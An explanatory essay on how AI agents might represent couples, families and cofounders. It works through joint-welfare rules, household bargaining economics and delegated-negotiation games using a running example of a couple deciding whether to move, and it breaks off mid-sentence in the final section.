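# AI agents that represent couples, families and cofounders

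## Whom an agent serves when two people share a life or a company

An AI agent is an AI system that advises, negotiates or acts for someone. The person whose instructions and interests it is meant to serve is its principal, a term lawyers and economists use for anyone who hires another to act for them. Developers mostly design agents to serve one principal at a time. This design works less well for couples, relatives and business partners, who increasingly ask agents questions whose answers also affect someone else, such as where a couple will live, who will take in an ageing father, or how much of the company each founder will keep.

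Suppose Ana has a job offer in another city and her partner, Ben, would rather stay. Ana asks an agent to help her make the move happen, and Ben asks an agent to help him keep them where they are. Both requests are ordinary, but neither person has said how much the other's wishes should count. That is part of an agent's mandate, meaning what it has authority to pursue, for whom, and within what limits. Ana might mean "get Ben to agree" or "find out whether there is a version of this that Ben could be happy with". She could type the same words for either, and an agent that guesses wrong will harm her even though it follows her instructions exactly.

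### Three ways to set it up

Ana and Ben could each have an advocate agent, which serves one person and negotiates with the other person or the other person's agent. Each of them instructs only their own agent. If Ana's agent discovers that Ben's employer has an office in the new city, it uses that fact on Ana's behalf.

Or they could share one agent, which takes instructions from both of them and makes or carries out joint decisions for them. It might compare rents in the two cities, draft Ana's reply to the employer and book the removal van. When their instructions conflict, for example if one says to accept the offer and the other says to hold off for now, the agent needs a rule for whose to follow, and Ana and Ben may never have agreed on one.

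A mediator agent helps two people reach their own agreement and represents neither of them. Both talk to it, and either can ask it to slow down or go back over a point, but not to push for the outcome they prefer. It has no authority to accept the job or turn it down.

In practice, the same chatbot can take on all of these roles in one evening. Ana consults it alone, then passes the phone to Ben so he can give his side, then asks it to send the email, and its role changes twice without anyone saying so.

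### Why a partner is not a counterparty

Ana and Ben are close principals, meaning people who share money, children, a home or a company, and who usually care about each other. Their position differs from that of two strangers haggling over a used car. The strangers will probably never meet again, so a seller who gets a little extra keeps it and hears no more about it, even if the buyer is disappointed. If Ana does the same to Ben, she will hear about it for years. Unlike the strangers, they also share property, so some of what she wins from him comes out of what they own together. And if Ben is miserable in the new city, Ana is worse off too.

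Two further differences affect what an agent may do. First, close principals know each other's secrets, so an agent working for Ana starts out with information about Ben that a stranger's agent wouldn't have, such as what he earns and what frightens him. Second, leaving does them more harm. A car buyer's fallback, meaning what they get if there is no agreement, is another car. Ana and Ben's might be a long-distance relationship, a resentful year in the same flat, or a separation. Threatening to walk away does damage even if nobody carries out the threat.

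Close relationships have these features to different degrees. Parents and young children share nearly everything and the children cannot leave, but they are not equals, because the parents hold legal authority and a small child cannot set the terms on which an agent acts. Adult siblings caring for a parent did not choose each other, often keep separate households and money, and may own nothing together until they inherit. The parent has the most at stake in their arguments but may not be talking to any agent. Cofounders are the most like the strangers with the car. They have shares, contracts and often a written price for leaving, and some of them barely knew each other when they started. But they also know where their company is weak, and a bad enough quarrel can destroy it.

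The same arrangement can therefore suit one pair and insult another. Two founders dividing equity are unlikely to be surprised if each brings a lawyer, but someone who brought a lawyer to a talk with their partner about moving house would signal distrust.

### Assistants with room for one user

Current assistants work badly for these people because of how developers build them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace the problem to the format of the training data. A language model learns from conversations with one slot each for the developer's instructions, the user and the assistant, and none for a second user. When two people write to the same assistant, the interfaces that the researchers tested put both people's messages in the single user slot, labelled by sender. Later training usually reduces people's preferences to one score for the model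 to maximise, and a single score cannot show that an answer pleased Ana and hurt Ben.

With one principal, the agent's task has a simple form: give every possible action $a$ a value $u(a)$ and choose the highest. For several principals Yang and colleagues write the task as

$$\max_{a} \sum_i w_i\, U_i(a) \quad \text{subject to } a \text{ being permitted}$$

Here $U_i(a)$ is how well the action serves person $i$, and $w_i$ is the priority that person gets. The permission rules cover whose instruction takes precedence and who may see what. The weights have to come from outside the model. In the researchers' own tests, the scenario sets them, so that a chief executive outranks an engineer or everyone required at a meeting counts equally. The researchers leave to future work weights that differ by person or task and have no stated policy behind them. Most couples are in that situation. Nobody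 has ranked Ana above Ben, and equal weights settle little when the couple can choose only one job and one city. Without an explicit rule, the researchers warn, a model may side with whoever words the request most forcefully, which in a household could be the person who is already more forceful.

Memory is also designed for one user. ChatGPT now builds its memory through a background process that reads across many past conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a summary page where the user can review and correct what the system has stored about them, including their work, hobbies, travel and dietary rules. If Ana and Ben share a login, the process has to fit both their lives into one summary. If they keep separate accounts, each account stores information about the other person, who cannot see or correct it.

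### What happens when other people come in anyway

People still use these single-user systems around others. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews how that happens and what goes wrong. The reviewers searched five research databases for work from January 2022 to September 2026 and found 4,086 records. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they read 237 papers in full and kept 48. They found ten more through Google Scholar and by following citations, for a total of 58 studies, 38 of them published in 2026. In these they identified 118 "risk instances", traceable cases in which an assistant organised around one user came to involve somebody else and an identifiable risk followed. Studies provided their own evidence, such as experiments or interviews, for 94 of these instances. The other 24 were argued for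 but not demonstrated.

The review distinguishes five routes by which another person becomes involved, and all five could occur in Ana and Ben's flat. They might use one assistant together, on a shared account or a speaker in the kitchen. Ana's assistant might write to Ben, or to Ben's assistant, on her behalf. Their separate accounts might rely on the same stored memory or other backend systems, so that data leaks between the accounts without either of them doing anything. Ana might give her assistant access to her email, which contains a lot about Ben. Or a microphone might pick up Ben talking to someone else.

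Chen and colleagues sort the risks into five kinds.

| Kind of risk | Instances | An example from the reviewed studies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about who is speaking, or when to speak | 20 | A household assistant attaches one person's history to another |
| Information crossing from one person to another | 52 | A shared voice assistant repeats one user's sensitive disclosure to the next |
| Poor coordination of a joint task | 17 | A group itinerary leaves out one traveller's preferences |
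| Confusion over authority | 21 | An agent negotiating for one person reveals that person's limits under pressure from the other side |
| Disruption of social relations | 8 | Private prompts about a disagreement, visible on a shared account, become ammunition in a confrontation |

These numbers show where researchers have looked, not how often things go wrong in use, and a single study could supply several instances. Companies and other organisations are the most common setting, with 31 of the 118 instances, while households and families supply only 6. So the small count for damaged relationships is weak evidence that such damage is rare. The findings on information probably apply best to households, since people who live together have more to leak and more occasions to leak it. Those on authority apply least well, because many of them depend on a formal hierarchy.

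Only 32 of the 118 instances came with a response that someone had built or tested. Another 70 had only a proposal, and 16 had nothing. For joint planning, the reviewers found no demonstrated method that reliably turns several people's preferences into a plan that is both workable and fair, which is roughly what a shared agent has to do.

### What people can use in late 2026

The large companies are selling agents that each serve one person. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (September 2026) presents an agent that runs on its own virtual machine alongside one person's data, and each person decides how much access their Muse gets. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* describes it as an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, published later that month, presents always-on agents as "an extension of you". OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people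 in ChatGPT* announced on December 2, 2026 that Plus subscribers worldwide could have one. One of its examples of everyday help is an agent that watches for apartments matching "your budget and preferences". That service is useful to Ana, but it searches for a home for two people using one person's criteria.

If Ana and Ben each turn on such a product, they have something close to advocate agents without having chosen that arrangement. The makers expected the other side to be a shop or an internet provider, but the product acts for the account holder whoever the other side is.

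Products for two or more people have fared less well. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a feature that let users bring friends, family or coworkers into one conversation with the assistant and kept each person's private memory out of it. No other mass-market chatbot feature came as close to letting Ana and Ben speak to the assistant together. Since July 9, 2026, nobody can start or join a group chat. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, the company is simplifying the product but still wants to make it more collaborative. Existing groups can continue for now, except in the UK, where they are read-only. A more limited kind of sharing has since returned. Users can share a scheduled task, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) specify that the recipient gets an independent copy, so two people who share a weekly budget check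 each run their own. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a "shared surface" for people and agents. The company has also advertised for a product manager to work on families, carers and older people, as Сизов (2026) reported in *ChatGPT проникає глибше в домогосподарства*, relayed from TechCrunch in July.

Smaller firms do build AI for relationships. CoupleWork, cofounded by a couples counsellor, offers an AI coach called Maxine. According to *AI is the World's largest Relationship Therapist* (Cockrell and Fabrikant, 2026), Maxine asks about the pattern behind a complaint before endorsing it. It also screens sensitive messages for signs of fear or control, and stops ordinary coaching if it finds them. Maxine is meant to send the user back to their partner calmer and more honest, so it is neither an advocate nor a joint decision-maker. This description comes from the founders,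 who gave no figures on how well the screening works.

### Has anyone tried this with real couples?

Researchers have tested AI between real partners several times, but always as a helper with the conversation. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 36 couples to one of three versions of a chatbot that led them through personal questions. One version only asked the questions, a second also encouraged the person answering, and a third did both and also prompted the partner to respond supportively. The second and third versions both led people to disclose more deeply, but only the third reliably made couples feel closer.

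In *SpeakSoftly*, Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026) built a chat application for 18 couples that detects hostile messages and suggests gentler wording. This is about the closest the research comes to giving each partner their own agent, but the system doesn't negotiate for either of them. In *ASIDE* (2026), 10 couples went back over an old argument by text. Each partner separately corrected the AI's guesses about what they had felt, and then both saw the two accounts side by side. An earlier survey, *Design Framework for Conversational Agent in Couple relationships* (2025), likewise found agents built to facilitate and support, including one that carried and moderated messages between partners.

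No published study appears to have given each member of a real couple an agent to represent them and observed the results, and none of the studies above involves cofounders. The experiments that put agents on opposing sides use strangers. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026), people bargained in groups of three with help from an AI adviser, a coach that commented on their offers, or a delegate that bargained for them. The software gave each player an animal name to keep them anonymous. These players had no shared lease or history, and they would not have to live together after the game. Lessons from such games may well apply to Ana and Ben, but each lesson needs a separate argument that it does.

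## What joint welfare means when people care about each other

An agent that tries to do what is best for Ana and Ben together needs a single ranking of their options. Joint welfare is the usual name for a measure that provides one, using a stated rule to combine how well each person fares. There are many such rules, and they can rank the same options differently.

Suppose the decision about Ana's job has come down to three options: they move to the new city, they compromise and Ana takes the job but works from home most weeks, or they stay and Ana turns the job down. Each person gets a score for how well their own life would go under each option, leaving out for now their feelings about the other's life.

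| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum | Score of the worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Compromise | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Stay | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 |

### Three rules for the same three options

The simplest rule is to add the scores. Move wins with 12, because Ana gains 4 by moving instead of compromising and Ben loses only 3. A unit of wellbeing counts the same whoever gets it. Ben ends up with a score of 2, and the rule includes no penalty for that.

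The worse-off rule is to choose the option under which the person who fares worse does as well as possible. Here that is Compromise, where the lower score is 5. The rule protects Ben, but it would also deny Ana enormous gains to spare Ben a tiny loss. If moving gave Ana 100 and Ben 4.9, the rule would still favour Compromise.

A third rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, and it takes each person's fallback into account. For each option, subtract each person's fallback from their score and multiply the two gains:

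$$(u_{\text{Ana}} - d_{\text{Ana}}) \times (u_{\text{Ben}} - d_{\text{Ben}})$$

Here $u$ is a person's score and $d$ is their fallback. An option that leaves either person below their fallback is ruled out, since that person would do better by refusing. Among the rest, the product favours options that improve on both people's fallbacks, because it is small if either person's gain is small.

If failing to agree would mean a bitter separation, worth 1 to each of them, Move gets 9 × 1 = 9, Compromise gets 5 × 4 = 20 and Stay gets 1 × 6 = 6, so Compromise wins. But if Ana could take the job alone and live tolerably well, her fallback might be 5 while Ben's is still 1. Stay then drops out, because it gives her only 2. Move gets 5 × 1 = 5 and Compromise gets 1 × 4 = 4, so Move wins. Ben ends up 3 points lower because Ana's fallback improved, even though each option is worth the same to both of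 them as before.

So a developer who promises that an agent will maximise a couple's joint welfare has not specified the rule or, if it is Nash's rule, the fallback. In this example, either choice alone can determine where Ana and Ben live.

Nash's rule has a practical advantage, which is that its ranking doesn't depend on the scale each person uses. Nobody knows whether Ana's 6 and Ben's 6 stand for the same amount of wellbeing. If Ben tends to use bigger numbers and doubles all his scores, including his fallback, every product doubles and the ranking stays the same. Under addition, Move would fall from first place to last, with 14 against 16 for each of the others. An agent that adds scores relies on both people using numbers in the same way, which they may not do even when neither has a reason to exaggerate.

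More choice can also leave one partner worse off. Suppose Ana's employer first offers only the arrangement where she works from home. Compromise beats Stay under addition by 11 to 9, and Ben gets 5. If the employer then offers a full relocation as well, Move wins under addition and Ben drops to 2, although the couple has only gained an option. Gugl and Leroux study this problem for households in general, using a family of rules that includes addition and Nash's product. They prove that these rules ensure everyone gains or loses together from any change in what the household can produce only if a condition close to "transferable utility" holds. Utility is transferable when one person can pass wellbeing to another at a fixed rate, usually by paying them.

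### Adding in what they feel for each other

Ana and Ben do care about each other's lives, and the scores have so far ignored it. Call the caring weight α: how much one person values a unit of the other's wellbeing relative to a unit of their own. Ben's overall view of an option is then

$$U_{\text{Ben}} = \text{Ben's wellbeing} + \alpha \times \text{Ana's wellbeing}$$

and Ana's has the same form. To Ben, Move is worth 2 + 10α, Compromise 5 + 6α and Stay 7 + 2α. If α is 0 he wants to stay. Above 0.5 he prefers Compromise to Stay, and above 0.75 he prefers Move to Compromise. Ana prefers Move all along, unless she cares about Ben a good deal more than about herself. So once Ben's weight passes 0.75 they want the same thing and have nothing to bargain about. An advocate agent that held out for Stay, on the grounds that Stay is best for Ben's own life, would be fighting against what Ben wants.

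If both weights equal 1, Ana and Ben each value the other's score as much as their own. Each person's overall view is then the sum of the two scores, so they agree on the option with the largest sum, which here leaves Ben with a score of 2. If the weights are above 1, they can disagree again, with the sides reversed. If both weights were 1.5, Ana would argue for Compromise, for Ben's sake, and Ben would argue for Move, for Ana's.

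When people care about each other, an agent can go wrong by asking them how much they like each option and adding up the answers. Suppose Ana and Ben face a different decision, between two plans for their savings. Plan X gives Ana 6 and Ben 5, and plan Y gives Ana 4 and Ben 8. Ana's caring weight is 0 and Ben's is 0.8.

| | Ana's wellbeing | Ben's wellbeing | Sum of wellbeing | Ana's stated utility | Ben's stated utility | Sum of stated utilities |
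|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 9.8 | 15.8 |
| Y | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 11.2 | 15.2 |

On wellbeing alone, Y wins by 12 to 11. On stated utilities, X wins by 15.8 to 15.2. The agent has counted Ana's wellbeing twice, once in her own answer and again, at 80 percent, in Ben's. In general the sum of stated utilities comes to

$$(1+\alpha_{\text{Ben}}) \times \text{Ana's wellbeing} + (1+\alpha_{\text{Ana}}) \times \text{Ben's wellbeing}$$

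so the person who receives more care gets the larger weight. If the two cared equally, the extra factor would be the same for both and the ranking would not change. Here Ben's generosity costs him 3 points. He didn't even want to make that sacrifice: with all his concern for Ana included, he still prefers Y.

If α measures how Ben feels, it is fair to count the pleasure he takes in Ana's happiness, because that pleasure is part of his wellbeing. The case for counting it is weaker if α measures what he is willing to do for her. But even if α measures feelings, an agent that works this way will keep steering money and effort towards whichever partner cares less, and many people would call that unfair regardless of the total wellbeing.

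The obvious repair, asking each person how an option would be for them and setting the other's feelings aside, can also go wrong. In the move example, with Ben's weight again at 0.8 and Ana's at 0, an agent that looked only at each person's own life and applied the worse-off rule would recommend Compromise. Yet both prefer Move, Ana by 10 to 6 and Ben by 10 to 9.8. The agent would be recommending against a sacrifice that Ben wants to make. A more sensible procedure would first drop any option if both people prefer the same alternative, counting their concern for each other. It would then compare the remaining options by how each person's own life would go. In the move example, the first step leaves only Move. In the savings example, it drops neither plan, and adding wellbeing then selects Y.

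An agent cannot directly observe a person's caring weight, α. People may not be able to separate what is good for them from what is good because it pleases the other person, and someone who has deferred to the other person for years may sincerely report a high α.

### How economists modelled the household

Economists have argued about what joint welfare means since the 1950s, because they needed a theory of what families buy and how much they work. In *Bargaining and Distribution in Marriage* (1996), Lundberg and Pollak describe the standard approach as a "common preference" model, in which the family maximises one utility function as if it were one person. If a family has a single set of preferences, its choices should depend on its total income, not on which member receives it. Economists call this testable prediction income pooling.

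Paul Samuelson argued in 1956 that family members spend as a single shopper would once they reach a consensus on how to weigh one another's needs. His account is little help to Ana and Ben because it assumes a couple has already settled on a rule, and they haven't.

Gary Becker argued that a family can pursue a common goal without an agreement if one member, a benefactor, cares about the rest and has enough money to share with them. Under his "rotten kid theorem", as Bergstrom (1989) states it in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, if everyone receives gifts of money from a benevolent member, even selfish members will find it in their interest to maximise the family's total income, and the benefactor doesn't have to commit to rewards in advance.

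For example, suppose a selfish son can earn £30,000 in a distant town or £20,000 near home. If he stays near home, he can help his mother earn £100,000 instead of £70,000. She always splits the family's income equally between them. If he leaves, the total is £100,000 and his half is £50,000. If he stays, the total is £120,000 and his half is £60,000, so self-interest leads him to stay.

Bergstrom showed by examples that the theorem fails without transferable utility, and found the condition on people's utility functions that it needs. Each person's utility has to take the form

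$$A(x)\,m_i + B_i(x)$$

where $x$ is what the household does, $m_i$ is the money person $i$ has to spend, and $A(x)$ is the same for everybody. An extra pound may be worth more under one choice than another, but it must be worth the same to each member of the family. Free time can break this. If the son enjoys money more when he has leisure to spend it in, he can work too little and so become the person on whom his mother's next pound does the most good. She gives him more, and the family as a whole loses. The theorem also fails badly for all-or-nothing choices such as whether to move or whether to have a child, as Lundberg and Pollak later showed.

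The best argument for adding up Ana's and Ben's scores also relies on transferable utility. If Ana could transfer wellbeing to Ben one for one, they could move and she could give him 3.5 points by paying for his trips back and doing more of the housework. That would turn (10, 2) into (6.5, 5.5), which is better for both of them than Compromise. The couple could then choose the option with the largest total and share it out. But if Ben loses the chance to see his friends every week, Ana may not be able to make up for it, and then the larger total only means that she gains more than he loses.

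Pollak, one of Becker's main critics, credits him with putting the family on economists' agenda and describes the critics' own work as "reshaping tools Becker has fashioned". The first big change came around 1980, when Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown, and separately Marjorie McElroy and Mary Horney, gave husband and wife separate utilities and let them bargain, with divorce as the fallback if they couldn't agree. In these models, money affects decisions by changing how well each spouse would live alone, even if the household's total income stays the same. If Ana and Ben can transfer wellbeing freely, then under Nash's rule they move and split the gain over their fallbacks equally. With fallbacks of (1, 1), they end up with 6 each. With fallbacks of (5, 1), Ana gets 8 and Ben gets 4.

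Lundberg and Pollak proposed that many couples who fail to agree stay married but stop cooperating, which is a more plausible fallback than divorce in a dispute about the washing-up. Each partner looks after the tasks that custom assigns to them and contributes to shared goods only as much as suits them. Which fallback applies depends partly on whether the law lets one spouse leave without the other's consent. After a divorce, the parent who has the children collects any child allowance, whoever received it during the marriage. So if divorce is the fallback, the choice of which spouse receives the allowance during the marriage doesn't affect the bargain. If the fallback is an uncooperative marriage, the allowance strengthens the bargaining position of the spouse who receives it. An agent that wrongly assumes the alternative to agreement is a break-up will give bad advice, even if its bargaining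 formula is correct.

Pierre-André Chiappori's collective model, from 1988, leaves out the bargaining process altogether. It assumes only that the couple reach a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that no available alternative would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Udry (1995), in *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household*, writes such an outcome as the solution to

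$$\max\; U_F + \lambda\, U_M$$

where $F$ and $M$ are the woman and the man, and $\lambda$ is some positive weight. This is the weighted sum that Yang and colleagues used for agents with several users, except that here nobody sets the weight. The economist infers it from what the couple did, and it shows who got their way as much as what was good for them. In Ana and Ben's case, a weight on Ben below about 1.33 gives Move, a weight between 1.33 and 2 gives Compromise, and anything higher gives Stay. All three options are efficient, so an agent with no instruction except to avoid waste would have no reason to choose one over another.

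### Does it matter who gets the money?

The best-known test of pooling used a change in British policy. Until the late 1970s, much of the state's support for children was a tax allowance, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. Between 1977 and 1979, child benefit replaced both this allowance and the older family allowances, according to Revenuebenefits' *Child Benefit and Guardian's Allowance*. The new payment went to the mother. Fisher (2015), in *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption*, puts the amount shifted from fathers to mothers at 6 percent of average household spending.

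Lundberg, Pollak and Terence Wales compared what families spent on clothes before and after, because it is easy to tell which family member clothes are for. Spending on women's and children's clothes rose relative to spending on men's, which shouldn't happen if families pool their income. Jennifer Ward-Batts later repeated the comparison with records of individual households. Fisher reports that Ward-Batts's estimates imply spending on women's clothes rose by about 22 percent and spending on men's clothes fell by about 43 percent. The share of income going to toys and pocket money also rose, and the share going to cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff fell.

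Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found a serious problem with the original result. Couples without children, whom the policy did not affect, had also increased their spending on women's clothes relative to men's. Perhaps fashions or prices had changed for everyone. Ward-Batts found no similar shifts among childless couples in her data, so the two disagree about the most important comparison.

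Another possible explanation, unrelated to bargaining, is that people spend a benefit on children because it has the word "child" in its name. *Who Benefits from Child Benefit?* (Blow, Walker and Zhu, 2007) discusses Dutch evidence for this labelling effect but finds nearly the opposite in Britain between 1980 and 2000. Parents spent unexpected increases in the benefit disproportionately on themselves, with as much as half of each extra pound going on alcohol. Single parents did much the same, so a shift of power between partners can't be the reason. The paper concludes that parents already protect spending on their children from unexpected changes in income, good or bad, so windfalls go to the adults. If this is right, an agent that saw only the family's receipts could wrongly infer that the parents were selfish.

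Fisher tested pooling again with a 2003 reform. A new child tax credit went to whichever partner the couple named as the children's main carer, whereas earlier credits had usually been paid through the main earner's wages. By that October, 87 percent of payments to couples went to the woman. For a family with two children, the credit came to about 8 percent of weekly spending. Fisher compared 3,757 low-income and middle-income couples, since the reform affected the poorer ones much more. This time, spending on clothing did not detectably change for either sex. The poorer couples cut gambling by about 34 percent and spent more on toys and home improvements. The poorest spent less on holidays.

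Fisher explains the last two results by suggesting that a man who thinks the relationship might end would prefer a holiday now to a kitchen he may not be there to use, but the survey had no question about this. The evidence on gambling is also weaker than the headline figure suggests, because the change was not statistically significant when Fisher measured gambling as a share of spending. Even so, the two British reforms together make simple pooling hard to believe. They also show that the purchases couples disagree about can change within a generation. Fisher suggests that clothes had become cheap enough that couples no longer argued about them.

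### Farms where moving the manure would have grown more food

A household can avoid waste without pooling its income. Udry cites data on what Canadian and Taiwanese families buy, which contradicted the single-utility model but were consistent with efficiency. His own study put efficiency to a harder test in Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives farm separate plots. Each person largely decides how to farm their own, and custom lets them use much of the harvest as they like. A research institute followed 150 households in six villages, visiting them about every ten days. Udry used three seasons of its records, covering 4,655 plots.

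Udry compared plots in the same household, planted with the same crop in the same year. Women's plots yielded about 30 percent less than similar plots farmed by men. They received far less labour from men, somewhat less from children, and virtually no manure. An efficient household would give similar plots similar amounts of labour and fertiliser, whoever farmed them. Each extra load of manure on a field does less good than the load before it, so the household could have grown more food by moving some manure from the husband's plots to the wife's. Udry estimates that poor allocation between plots reduced output by about 6 percent.

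Women might have had worse land. Udry adjusted for soil type, slope and distance from the home, but no survey records everything about a field. *Gender Gap in Agricultural Productivity and Differences in Crop Choice* (Nikiema and Bitibale, 2024), which returned to individually managed plots in Burkina Faso, still describes as unresolved how much of the gender gap is explained by observed or unobserved factors. Udry also found no gap in the Sahelian region, the country's poorest. By a broader measure, similar plots differed much less within a household than between households in the same village. Later research in rural Burkina Faso found that nuclear families came close to efficiency and extended families did not. The researchers attributed this to closer relatives caring more about each other and so sharing more.

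The most likely reason for the waste, if it was waste, is that the harvest from her plot was largely hers, so moving manure there would have raised the household's total but left him with less. A couple needs to trust that both of them will benefit from the gain. An agent that told them only that the household could produce 6 percent more would leave out what each of them most wanted to know, which is whether they would share in it.

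### Couples at a bank in the Philippines

In an experiment reported in *Spousal Control and Intra-Household Decision Making*, Ashraf (2009) invited 146 married couples to a rural bank on Mindanao and gave each spouse 200 pesos, about a day's wage. In the main decision, each person could put the money into their own account, put it into their spouse's or a joint account, or take a voucher for their own clothes. Only the person named on the voucher could use it, and it expired within two weeks, so a spouse could not easily undo the choice at home.

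Ashraf randomly assigned the couples to one of three conditions. In the first, husbands and wives sat in separate rooms and neither knew what the other had been offered. In the second, they sat in the same room and chose without talking, knowing that each would see the other's choice afterwards. In the third, they had to discuss the choice before making it. The men's choices varied a great deal between conditions.

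| What the men chose | In private | Seen afterwards | After talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account | 52% | 23% | 32% |
| Wife's or joint account | 23% | 19% | 38% |
| Clothes voucher for himself | 25% | 58% | 30% |

Filipino custom expects a husband to hand his earnings to his wife, who gives him an allowance. The Tagalog word *kupit*, which means to pilfer in small amounts, also describes a husband keeping back some of his earnings. Given this custom, Ashraf explains, a man can hide money if his wife won't find out about it, but if she will, he does better to spend it before she can claim it. Once she has told him in person what she wants, he has more to lose by defying her, and handing the money over becomes the most common choice, though still not the choice of a majority.

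Women's choices shifted less overall. But women whose husbands controlled the savings behaved like men whose wives did, which suggests that the behavior depended more on control over money than on sex. Those subgroups were small, since only about a quarter of people said the wife alone made the savings decisions and about 15 percent said the husband alone did. The comparison across the three conditions is more reliable because people were randomly assigned to them.

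### An agent with one utility for the whole household

Suppose Ana and Ben use a budgeting agent that assumes they have one set of preferences and learns those preferences from their bank statements, an easy source. The British evidence suggests that a couple's spending also depends on who receives the money. If Ben loses his job and the couple's spending shifts towards what Ana likes, the agent will infer that the household's tastes have changed and start recommending more of what Ana likes. Ben may have the same tastes as before but feel less entitled to argue. An agent that treats past spending as the goal will tend to preserve the balance of power that produced it.

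Asking them is better, but Ashraf's results mean what they say may depend on who will see it. It isn't obvious which of her three conditions, if any, shows what the men really wanted. If Ben tells an agent one thing alone and another with Ana beside him, the agent shouldn't average the two answers or assume the private one is the honest one. It has learned that the subject is sensitive between them, which a single utility function can't represent.

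None of the tests involved AI, and their subjects were married or cohabiting couples, many of them poor, so the percentages won't carry over to a couple like Ana and Ben. The failure of the single-utility assumption probably will, because it appeared in such different places and because the assumption holds only under demanding conditions. The evidence applies less directly to adult siblings, but they often keep separate money, so there is even less reason to expect them to act as one. Adding up individual welfare makes the most sense for cofounders. They can choose the plan that makes the company worth most and use shares or cash to compensate whoever loses out, as long as shares or cash can make up for the loss. That may not be possible when founders quarrel over who gets to be chief executive, because the one who gives way may refuse any amount.

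## One agent for each person, and what hard bargaining gains and costs

If Ana and Ben each have an advocate agent, they don't need a formula for joint welfare, because the outcome is whatever the two agents agree on. Lawyers and trade union officials have long bargained for people this way.

### The case for an advocate

The main attraction is that each person knows whose side their agent is on. Ben can tell his agent that he dreads being lonely in the new city without worrying that it will decide Ana's salary matters more. A shared agent would have to compare the two, possibly with weights that neither of them had seen. Separate agents have to trade openly, so if Ben's agent agrees to an earlier move in return for a paid trip home every month, it can tell him exactly what it gave up and what he got for it.

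An advocate also helps when one person argues better than the other. Suppose Ana thinks fast and talks a lot, while Ben goes quiet and agrees late at night to things he regrets the next morning. His agent doesn't get tired. It can ask him what he wants when Ana isn't there, put his answer in writing, and return to a point they skipped. If Ben has deferred to Ana for years, it can ask whether he still wants to.

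On the other hand, the agent has only the information Ben gives it, and it may turn a passing complaint into a demand. Ana may take a polished case from Ben's agent as a sign that he no longer trusts her enough to talk. Economists also explained, long before AI agents existed, why two agents that each bargain well for their own principal can leave both principals worse off.

### Sending someone tougher than yourself

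In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a negotiator can gain by having fewer options. If Ben believes that Ana cannot accept anything less than a full move, he has to choose between moving and having no agreement, and he may give in. Ana would struggle to convince him herself, because he knows she relents when he is upset. An AI agent with fixed instructions and no feelings for Ben would not relent. One of Schelling's examples of this tactic was using a human agent whose instructions are hard to change, or who has their own reasons to hold out.

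In the 1980s John Vickers, and separately Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, applied the idea to companies. The owner of a firm can gain by paying the manager for sales as well as profit, because a rival that expects an aggressive manager will produce less. But the rival's owner has the same incentive, and if both owners do it, the firms produce more, prices fall, and both owners earn less than if they had told their managers to maximise profit. Delegation can also make bargaining softer. When firms compete by setting prices instead of output, each owner does better with a gentler manager, and both can earn more.

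A tough agent also works as a commitment only if the other side knows its instructions and believes they won't change. Ben knows that Ana can rewrite her agent's instructions in ten seconds, so her agent may gain little by holding out. It can still cause a deadlock if Ben's agent holds out too.

### The same game for selfish people and for a couple

A small game shows what people gain and lose when their agents bargain hard. A soft agent says what its principal needs, looks for trades, and gives way on points that matter little. A hard agent opens with high demands, hides any flexibility, and concedes last. The numbers show how well each person's own life goes, with Ana's listed first.

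| | Ben's agent is soft | Ben's agent is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent is soft** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Ana's agent is hard** | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

Suppose for now that Ana cares only about her own number. If Ben's agent is soft, a hard agent gets her 7 instead of 6. If Ben's agent is hard, a hard agent gets her 4 instead of 3. A hard agent is therefore her dominant choice, meaning it is better for her whatever Ben's side does. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma in which selfish people both send hard agents and get 4 each, when two soft agents would have got them 6 each.

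Now give Ana a caring weight of α. If Ben's agent is soft, she prefers a soft agent when

$$6 + 6\alpha > 7 + 3\alpha$$

and if Ben's agent is hard, she prefers a soft one when

$$3 + 7\alpha > 4 + 4\alpha$$

Both conditions reduce to α > 1/3. In either case, Ana gains 1 and Ben loses 3 when she switches from soft to hard, so soft is dominant once she values his loss at more than a third of her own. This threshold depends on the payoffs. If Ana gained 2 and Ben still lost 3, she would need a weight above two thirds.

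Suppose both weights are 0.5. If Ana and Ben choose for themselves, they both choose soft and get 6 each, and each values that outcome at 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 9. If they each use an agent and tell it only to get the best result for them personally, both agents go hard. Ana and Ben then get 4 each, and each values that outcome at 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. The couple faces a prisoner's dilemma only in the second case, because the agents' instructions leave out how Ana and Ben feel about each other.

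Unequal caring causes a different problem. If Ben's weight is 0.8 and Ana's is 0, soft is dominant for him and hard is dominant for her, so she gets 7 and he gets 3. An agent faithful to Ben's wishes will let this happen. Going hard would raise his own score to 4, but he values that outcome at only 7.2, compared with 8.6 for going soft. So an advocate protects the quieter person only as much as that person wants protecting. Beyond that, it can only show him the pattern and ask whether he is content with it.

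Repetition can also keep agents soft, even when the people behind them are selfish. Let the discount factor, δ, be how much the next negotiation counts relative to the present one. Suppose each agent stays soft until the other goes hard, and after that is always hard. Staying soft is worth 6 in every round. Going hard once gets 7 now and 4 in every later round. Soft is at least as good when

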